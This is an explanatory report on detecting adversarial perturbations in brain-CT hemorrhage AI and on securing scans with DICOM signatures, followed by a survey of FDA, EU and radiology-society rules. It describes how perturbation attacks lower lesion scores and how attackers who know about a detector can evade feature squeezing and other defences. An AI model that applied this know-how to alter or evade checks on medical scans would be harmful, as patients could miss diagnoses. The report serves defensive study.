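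One detection method compares a model's predictions for an image before and after simplifying it. The program can simplify the image by reducing the number of grey levels. To keep i bits per pixel, it multiplies each value between 0 and 1 by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. It can also smooth the image, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The difference between the two predictions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all classes, so it lies between 0 and 2. Suppose an attack has lowered a hemorrhage probability from 0.90 to 0.40, and smoothing brings it back to 0.90. The probability of no hemorrhage then changes from 0.60 to 0.10, and the total difference is 1.0.

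Whether 1.0 is enough for an alarm depends on how much simplification changes the model's output on clean images. On everyday photographs, Xu and colleagues had to set the threshold at 1.21 to keep false alarms near 5%, so their detector would have missed this attack. A threshold for brain CT would have to be set using clean head scans.

On photographs, the best combination of simplifications detected 85.9% of successful attacks, with false alarms on 8.3% of clean images. It detected over 90% of attacks that use optimization to find a very small perturbation, but only 64% of BIM attacks and 43% of FGSM attacks. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports detection rates for the optimization attacks of 98.8% on handwritten digits and 87.5% on small colour photographs. Xu and colleagues suspect that simplification removes small changes well and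 larger ones badly, which would explain why FGSM, the oldest and simplest attack, was the hardest to detect. *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection* argues that such detectors, with fixed settings and a single threshold, often struggle when the attacks vary.

Feature squeezing has also been used in brain imaging, but to correct attacks rather than detect them. Yinusa and Faezipour, in *A multi-layered defense against adversarial attacks in brain tumor classification* (2025), used a network that classifies MRI images as healthy or as one of three tumour types. It was right on 96% of clean images, 32% under FGSM and 13% under PGD, both with ε = 0.01. Combining adversarial training with a reduction to 16 grey levels and a slight blur raised accuracy to 54% under FGSM and 47% under PGD.

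Their program never compares the answers before and after squeezing, so it can't report altered images. They list detection as future work. Their experiments varied the attack settings but never removed the squeezing, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from squeezing and how much from the training.

The averages also hide a serious weakness. Under FGSM attack, the network identified only 16% of meningiomas after the defence, down from 29% before it. Under PGD, more than a third of the images it classified as tumour-free contained a tumour, which a triage tool would miss.

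Squeezing has particular problems on head CT. Sixteen grey levels across the brain window are 5.3 HU apart, more than the 4.3 HU contrast of a three-hour stroke. Scanner noise partly compensates by scattering pixel values over neighbouring levels, which preserves the average brightness of a patch, but it also preserves the average effect of a perturbation. In the linear example, the attack would survive rounding almost unchanged, so the model's answers before and after squeezing would agree. Photographs have much less noise, so results on photographs may overstate how well reducing grey levels works on CT.

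Smoothing would remove more of a fine-grained perturbation, but also some lesions. Dong and colleagues warn that the features that matter in a medical image often occupy only a few pixels. A 3 × 3 pixel median filter would erase a film of blood one pixel wide. The hemorrhage score of an unaltered scan would then fall, and the detector would falsely report an attack.

### Checks that could suit brain CT

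A detector could use physical properties of CT that photographs lack. The ideas in this part are suggestions with rough calculations, not results from tests on head scans.

A detector could examine a scan's noise, but a perturbation adds only a little fine structure to the noise from the scanner itself. If every pixel moved up or down by 1 HU, noise of 3.4 HU would rise by 4%, to 3.54 HU. A change of 0.32 HU would raise it by 0.4%. Switching to neural reconstruction had a much larger effect, lowering the noise in the head scans of Okimoto and colleagues by about a third, so a detector can't identify an attack from the overall amount of noise.

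An altered scan's texture might reveal the perturbation. Neighbouring pixels in a CT scan have related noise because each X-ray beam contributes to many of them, and a perturbation computed from a network's gradient need not follow that pattern. *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* describes a detector for ordinary images by Liu and colleagues that models the differences between adjacent pixels, an idea they borrowed from programs that look for messages hidden in pictures. On CT, such a detector would need a model of the normal texture for each scanner and reconstruction method. It would probably miss attacks on the raw measurements, because the scanner's software then gives the image its usual texture.

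A detector could also check whether the scores of neighboring slices agree. A hemorrhage usually extends over several slices, so a slice with a low score between two with high scores is suspicious. The second network in the Burduja system already reads the slices in order, although its purpose is to improve accuracy. However, a small bleed can appear on a single slice, and the check would raise a false alarm on the kind of lesion that is easiest to overlook. It would also miss an attack that lowered the scores of all the slices together.

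Checking for plausible HU values seems the least promising approach. A change of 1 HU leaves every tissue well within its normal range, and the choice of reconstruction method can shift white matter by several times as much. A range check could catch a damaged file or a crude edit, but it wouldn't catch a good forgery, because forged blood at 55 HU has a normal value.

A hospital could also run two lesion detectors from different companies and look for disagreements, since a perturbation that fools one design often fails to fool another. But ordinary disagreements would far outnumber those caused by attacks. In the Stockholm comparison, Aidoc and the next best product disagreed on at least 47 of the 176 scans with bleeding, although nobody had attacked either.

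### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose attackers alter 10 of every 100,000 head scans, and a detector flags 90% of altered scans and 1% of unaltered ones. For every 100,000 scans, it will flag 9 altered scans and about 1,000 unaltered ones, so only about 0.9% of the flagged scans will have been altered.

In general, if a share p of scans is altered, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then the chance that an alarm is real is

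p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The figure of 10 in 100,000 is invented. There is no confirmed case of an altered scan in a hospital, so the true rate could be far lower, in which case an even smaller share of the alarms would be real. The table applies the same assumption to detection rates that researchers have measured on other images.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms |
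|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| Random noise (X-ray, MRI and retina) | 94.8% | 3.0% | 9 | 3,000 |
| Feature squeezing (everyday photographs) | 85.9% | 8.3% | 9 | 8,300 |

All three find about nine of the ten altered scans, so the practical difference between them is the number of false alarms. Xu and colleagues argue that, in security generally, a detector with high accuracy but many false alarms is useless for many tasks if most inputs are harmless.

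The Stockholm hospital would need more than ten years to perform 100,000 emergency head scans at its usual pace. The detector in the worked example would give it nearly two false alarms a week and less than one real alarm a year. Staff who investigated every alarm would soon stop expecting to find an altered scan.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or one clean scan in 11,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector is this good would take about 33,000 clean scans without a single false alarm, but the largest public collection of brain CT has just over 25,000 scans, many of them with bleeding.

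Counting an alarm only when two detectors both raise it could help. If each had the rates in the worked example and their mistakes were unrelated, this would leave 8 real alarms and 10 false ones. But their mistakes would probably be related, because metal in the scan or patient movement is likely to cause false alarms in both. A digital signature from the scanner avoids this problem because checking it doesn't involve judging whether the pixels look altered.

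The harm from false alarms depends on what a hospital does with them. A total of 1,000 is far too many if each one starts a security investigation, but they do little harm if they only move scans up the reading list. In the queueing example with a radiologist who is busy 90% of the time, raising the share of scans with an alert from 5% to 6% would make the remaining patients wait less than a minute longer. The radiologist would read the altered scan early, so the attacker would fail to delay it. A detector could therefore be useful for triage even though almost every alarm is false, but it would be much less useful as evidence of tampering.

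### Attackers who know about the detector

All the detection rates above come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Xu and colleagues also tested feature squeezing on handwritten digits against an attack that was. When the attack could change pixels by any amount, it fooled both the network and the detector on 68% of the images, although many of the altered images looked plainly wrong to a person. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, it succeeded on at most 1%. Randomly varying the simplification reduced the unlimited attack's success rate to 17%, but the rate rose to 46.5% once the attack accounted for the randomness.

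The low success rate at 0.3 offers little reassurance about CT. Digit networks are unusually hard to attack, and 0.3 of the brain window is 24 HU. The medical networks in the Yale experiments failed at 0.004, so an attacker has far more room against them to evade a detector as well.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that nobody could design an attack to get past their noise check, because random noise destroys information, but they didn't test this. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) found that an informed attacker could evade five other published defences for medical imaging. The detection rates in these studies are therefore best read as what a hospital could expect against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

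## Signing scans at the scanner, and what rules require

A detector that looks for signs of tampering in a scan's pixels will sometimes be wrong. A hospital could instead check whether the file is still exactly the one the scanner produced. Mirsky and colleagues, the team that intercepted scans in an Israeli hospital, call this the best way to detect tampering. They want each scan to carry a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the scanner can produce.

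They also considered watermarking, which hides a signal in the image that tampering would damage. A watermark can show which part of an image someone changed, but it adds noise that might interfere with the diagnosis. The team found no medical product that used watermarking.

### How the scanner signs and the server checks

A signature combines a hash, which is a short code calculated from the data, with a pair of matching keys. The private key stays secret inside the scanner, and anyone may have the public key. A hospital could use them as follows:

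1. The scanner reconstructs a slice and calculates a hash of its pixels.
2. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. It writes the signature into the DICOM file, with a certificate that identifies the scanner and contains the public key.
4. The AI server receives the file and calculates the hash again from the pixels it has received.
5. It uses the public key to recover the original hash from the signature, and analyses the scan only if the two hashes match.

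A toy example shows why a change of 1 HU breaks the match. Suppose a slice has only four pixels, with values of 37, 41, 38 and 40 HU. To get the hash, multiply each value by its position, add up the results and keep the last digit:

1×37 + 2×41 + 3×38 + 4×40 = 393, so the hash is 3

RSA, a common signature method, then needs three numbers: n and e, which are public, and d, which is private.

signature = hash^d mod n

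recovered hash = signature^e mod n

"Mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose the hash is 3, with n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3. The scanner calculates 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 9, and this is the signature. The server calculates 9³ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 3, the original hash.

Now an attacker raises the third pixel from 38 to 39 HU. The sum becomes 396 and the hash 6, but the signature still gives 3, so the server detects that the file has changed. To sign the new hash, the attacker would need d. Anyone could work out d when n is 33, but in real systems n usually has more than 600 digits.

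The toy hash has another weakness. Raising the first pixel by 2 HU and lowering the second by 1 HU leaves the sum at 393, so the server would not detect the change. Cryptographers designed real hashes such as SHA-256 so that nobody can find a second image with the same hash. SHA-256 outputs 256 bits, and changing one pixel by 1 HU typically flips about half of them. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) advises manufacturers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks, a simpler kind of code, because they catch accidental errors but not deliberate changes.

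The signature check works equally well against every kind of perturbation. An attacker who knows everything about the lesion network still can't produce a valid signature, whereas the same knowledge helps to evade a perturbation detector. The check is also fast, because an ordinary computer can hash a 35-slice head CT, which is about 18 megabytes, in well under a second.

### Why encryption in transit is not enough

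TLS, the usual method of encryption in transit, has been part of DICOM since early 2000, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*. TLS protects only the connection between two machines. If it is set up properly, a device hidden on the cable, like the one in the Ben-Gurion test, could not read a scan or change it unnoticed.

But the gateway and the PACS each decrypt the scan when it arrives, so someone who controls either machine can alter it there. TLS will then carry the altered version to the next machine without detecting the change. DICOM's *Supplement 41*, which added signatures to the standard, explains that they are needed because a secure connection protects data in transit but provides no check over the lifetime of the file.

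DICOM also has an encrypted file format, intended mainly for discs and other storage media. A hospital has to decrypt these files before sending them over a DICOM network connection, so the format doesn't protect a scan on its way to the AI server.

The table compares the two methods, assuming that every connection uses TLS and that nobody has stolen the scanner's private key.

| Where someone changes the scan | Does TLS reveal it? | Does the AI server's signature check reveal it? |
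|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements, or the scanner's workstation before signing | No | No |
| Connection from the scanner | Yes | Yes |
| Gateway or PACS | No | Yes |
| AI server, after the check | No | No |
| Radiologist's workstation | No | No, but a check in the viewing software could |

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the pixels have not changed since the scanner signed them, but not that they were correct when signed. If someone altered the raw measurements, as Gandikota and colleagues did in simulated chest scans, the scanner would sign the false image like any other. An intruder who controls the scanner's workstation could also get altered scans signed without stealing the key. The FDA says more generally that cryptographic checks verify the integrity of data but not its validity.

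An attacker who controls the AI server can also defeat the signature check, either by skipping it or by altering the pixels afterward, when the software applies its intensity windows and shrinks the slices.

Signatures would therefore work better against some potential attackers than others. If a drug company perturbed signed scans it had received from hospitals, a regulator could tell. But a clinic that runs its own scanner might also control the signing, and could alter the images before signing them.

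A DICOM signature protects only the parts of the file that its creator lists. If it covered only the pixels, an attacker could put a healthy person's correctly signed scan under the patient's name. If it also covered the name, it would fail once software removed the patient's details, as Aidoc's hemorrhage tool does before it sends scans to the cloud. DICOM allows several signatures in one file, so the hospital could check one that covers the name and the cloud server could check another that doesn't.

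Each slice is normally a separate file with its own signature, so deleting a slice leaves the other signatures valid and could hide a bleed that appears on only that slice. DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2024) describes a remedy in which the archive confirms that it has every image from the examination and then signs a list of them.

An attacker could also alter the scan and delete the signature. Signature fields are optional in DICOM, so a file without them is still valid. The server needs a record of which scanners always sign, and must treat an unsigned scan from one of them as suspicious.

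If a scan fails the signature check during triage, it is safer for the server to move it up the reading list, as with a detector's alarms, than to refuse to analyse it. If the server refused, the doctor would see no alert, just as the attacker intended. The server should also notify the IT department.

### Harmless changes that break the match

Hospitals have good reasons to compress scans or resample them into thicker slices. Lossy compression and resampling change pixel values, so the scanner's signature no longer matches the file. The machine that made the change, such as a gateway, can add a new signature, but the AI server then has to trust that machine as well as the scanner. An intruder who controls the gateway can sign tampered scans, so its signature no longer shows that a scan is authentic.

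A signature can fail even when every pixel stays the same. Zhang, Ge and colleagues' proposed update to the standard, *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (2026), repeats a warning that software can split the pixel data in some compressed formats into different fragments. If the hash covers the compressed data, a new split can invalidate the signature. Hashing the uncompressed pixels should avoid the problem when the compression is lossless.

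These failures are false alarms from the signature check, and they could be as common as a detector's. But an engineer can trace them to a particular machine and fix them, which isn't possible when a detector flags ordinary noise.

### Why hospitals rarely use signatures

Nobody appears to have published a count of the scanners, PACS or AI products that support DICOM signatures, or of the hospitals that use them, so the available evidence is testimony. Mirsky and colleagues wrote in 2019 that some PACS suppliers offered the feature, but that they had never seen it in use. The radiologist Benoît Desjardins said in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* that most of the standard's security features can't be used because manufacturers haven't implemented them. He wants manufacturers to sign images at their source, and receiving systems to check the signatures routinely and warn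 when one is missing or can't be verified.

A researcher should be able to count the products that support signing by going through manufacturers' conformance statements. According to *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard*, compliance is voluntary and nobody certifies it, but manufacturers must declare in these statements which parts of the standard they support. The count would not show whether hospitals have switched signing on.

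Adoption is slow partly because the standard is voluntary. A signature is useful only if the scanner adds it and a PACS or AI server checks it, so neither scanner manufacturers nor AI server makers gain much by going first. Hospitals would have to ask for signing and checking at the same time.

Managing the keys is another obstacle. The server must be able to verify that a public key belongs to the scanner, which requires organisations that issue certificates, renew them and cancel them if someone steals a key. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* reported that the lack of such a system hampered the use of signatures in practice. Mirsky's account suggests that little had changed 12 years later.

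The standard's technology is also dated. Zhang and colleagues write that it still specifies a certificate format from 1993 that most certificate issuers and software libraries no longer support. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2024) allows modern hashes for signing, but it also allows MD5 and SHA-1, which security experts have abandoned for new signatures, and calls for software that checks signatures to handle the old hashes too. FDA advises manufacturers not to implement outdated algorithms, so a manufacturer would struggle to follow both the standard and FDA's advice.

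The known weakness of MD5 and SHA-1 is that someone can prepare two files with the same hash in advance. To alter a scan that the scanner has already signed, an attacker would have to make the altered file match an existing hash, which remains impractical even for these two algorithms.

The update would add eight signature profiles, four based on RSA and four on elliptic curves, a newer method. In March 2026 it was still a draft, with no decision on how products should handle decades of old signatures. It also leaves signatures that could withstand quantum computers for later. Even after the committee adopts the update, hospitals will have to wait for manufacturers to build it in, and many will keep their present scanners for years.

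Older scanners that can't sign images might not need replacing. In 1999, engineers described a gateway that accepts ordinary DICOM connections and forwards the images over TLS, and a similar box could sign the images. It would have to sit right next to the scanner, because if an intruder plugged in a device between the two, the box would sign whatever that device sent.

### What US law requires

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US law on medical devices has set security requirements for anyone who asks the FDA to authorise a "cyber device". The term covers products that include software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* expects many AI products to qualify. The requirements took effect after Aidoc's hemorrhage tool received its 2022 clearance but before the company's tool for blocked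 arteries received clearance in May 2026.

The law requires a manufacturer to have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities that emerge after the product is on the market, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide a list of the software components. These requirements are general and don't mention adversarial perturbations or require a test against them.

FDA's nonbinding guidance of February 2026 explains how to meet the requirements, and several of its recommendations would help against altered scans. FDA recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker can alter, drop and replay data on them. Manufacturers should also verify the integrity of all incoming data and decide in advance how the product will respond when a check fails. FDA also wants evidence that data came from a trusted source and stayed unchanged until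 it was checked. For a lesion detector, the natural reading is that the source is the scanner, and TLS on the last connection can't prove that a scan came from there unaltered. But FDA leaves the method open, and the manufacturer can't check signatures if the scanner doesn't sign its scans.

According to the FDA guidance, nobody can estimate the likelihood of a security incident from past events, so manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A lack of confirmed attacks on hospital scans would therefore not justify leaving perturbations out of a risk assessment.

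FDA recommends testing as well as risk assessment, but its list of tests does not include adversarial perturbations. The closest item is fuzz testing, which feeds a program many malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it misbehaves. This would probably miss a perturbed scan, because the file is valid, every HU value is plausible and nothing crashes. The experiments on brain MRI also showed that random changes rarely have the effect of computed ones. A penetration tester, whose job is to break into the product, could attack the network with PGD, but only if the manufacturer asked for it.

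The guidance's approach to product changes fits neural networks badly. FDA asks for less security documentation when a change is unlikely to affect security, and its examples include a change to an algorithm that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. Retraining a lesion detector seems to fit that description, but the experiments with adversarial training show that retraining can make a network much easier or harder to fool. Even networks trained in the same way differed in how they handled noise.

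The FDA has separate draft guidance for AI products, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025. It lists "model evasion", in which someone modifies an input to make a model misclassify it, among the security risks of AI, but sets no level of accuracy that a network must keep under attack. The final version, which would only make recommendations, is on the B-list of the FDA's agenda, below the agency's priorities. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Functions TPLC Draft Guidance Guide*, a consultant's guide from May 2026 (Chen, 2026), still treats the guidance as a draft.

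### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than the American rules because it includes adversarial examples in binding law. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk AI systems must take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk systems include medical software that an outside body must approve before it goes on sale, and a lesion detector would normally fall into this group. Providers can choose which measures to use, and Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular test.

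Under the 2024 text, this duty would begin for medical devices in August 2027. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed later dates and lighter treatment for such devices, so it is unclear when the duty will reach hospitals or what form it will take.

### What radiologists' own guidelines ask for

Two relevant documents come from a pair of American societies, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM, short for the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The first, the security white paper by Po-Hao Chen and colleagues, is not binding. It dates from 2025, although Keen reported on it as new guidance in September 2026. According to AuntMinnie, it is meant to replace the societies' 2019 guidelines on the privacy and security of electronic medical information. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine* mentions advice to monitor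 for adversarial threats, a phrase that could mean perturbed images or hostile activity in general.

The second document, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, concerns AI specifically. The College's council approved it at the 2026 annual meeting, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*. The text put to the council is also voluntary, and describes itself as an educational tool that does not set a legal standard of care. It doesn't mention adversarial inputs, but it calls for encryption in transit and in storage, and makes IT staff responsible for ensuring that images reach the AI software correctly and securely. It excludes AI that reconstructs images, so it doesn't cover the neural reconstruction methods that proved fragile in the chest CT simulations.

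The College asks each practice to test AI software on its own scans, covering a variety of scanners, protocols and image quality, and to decide beforehand what performance is acceptable. These are ordinary scans, so a network could do very well on them and still fail under attack, as the Yale MRI classifier did. A practice would usually need the manufacturer's help to test for this weakness.

Monitoring after installation could be more useful. The College wants practices to keep standardized records of when radiologists accept, reject or override the software's output, and to decide who may take the software offline. If a practice also recorded each hemorrhage that a radiologist found without an alert, it would be easy to notice if the software missed several obvious bleeds on scans from one scanner. The most likely cause would be a fault or a changed setting, but someone would investigate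 and could compare the AI server's copies with the originals if the scanner still had them.
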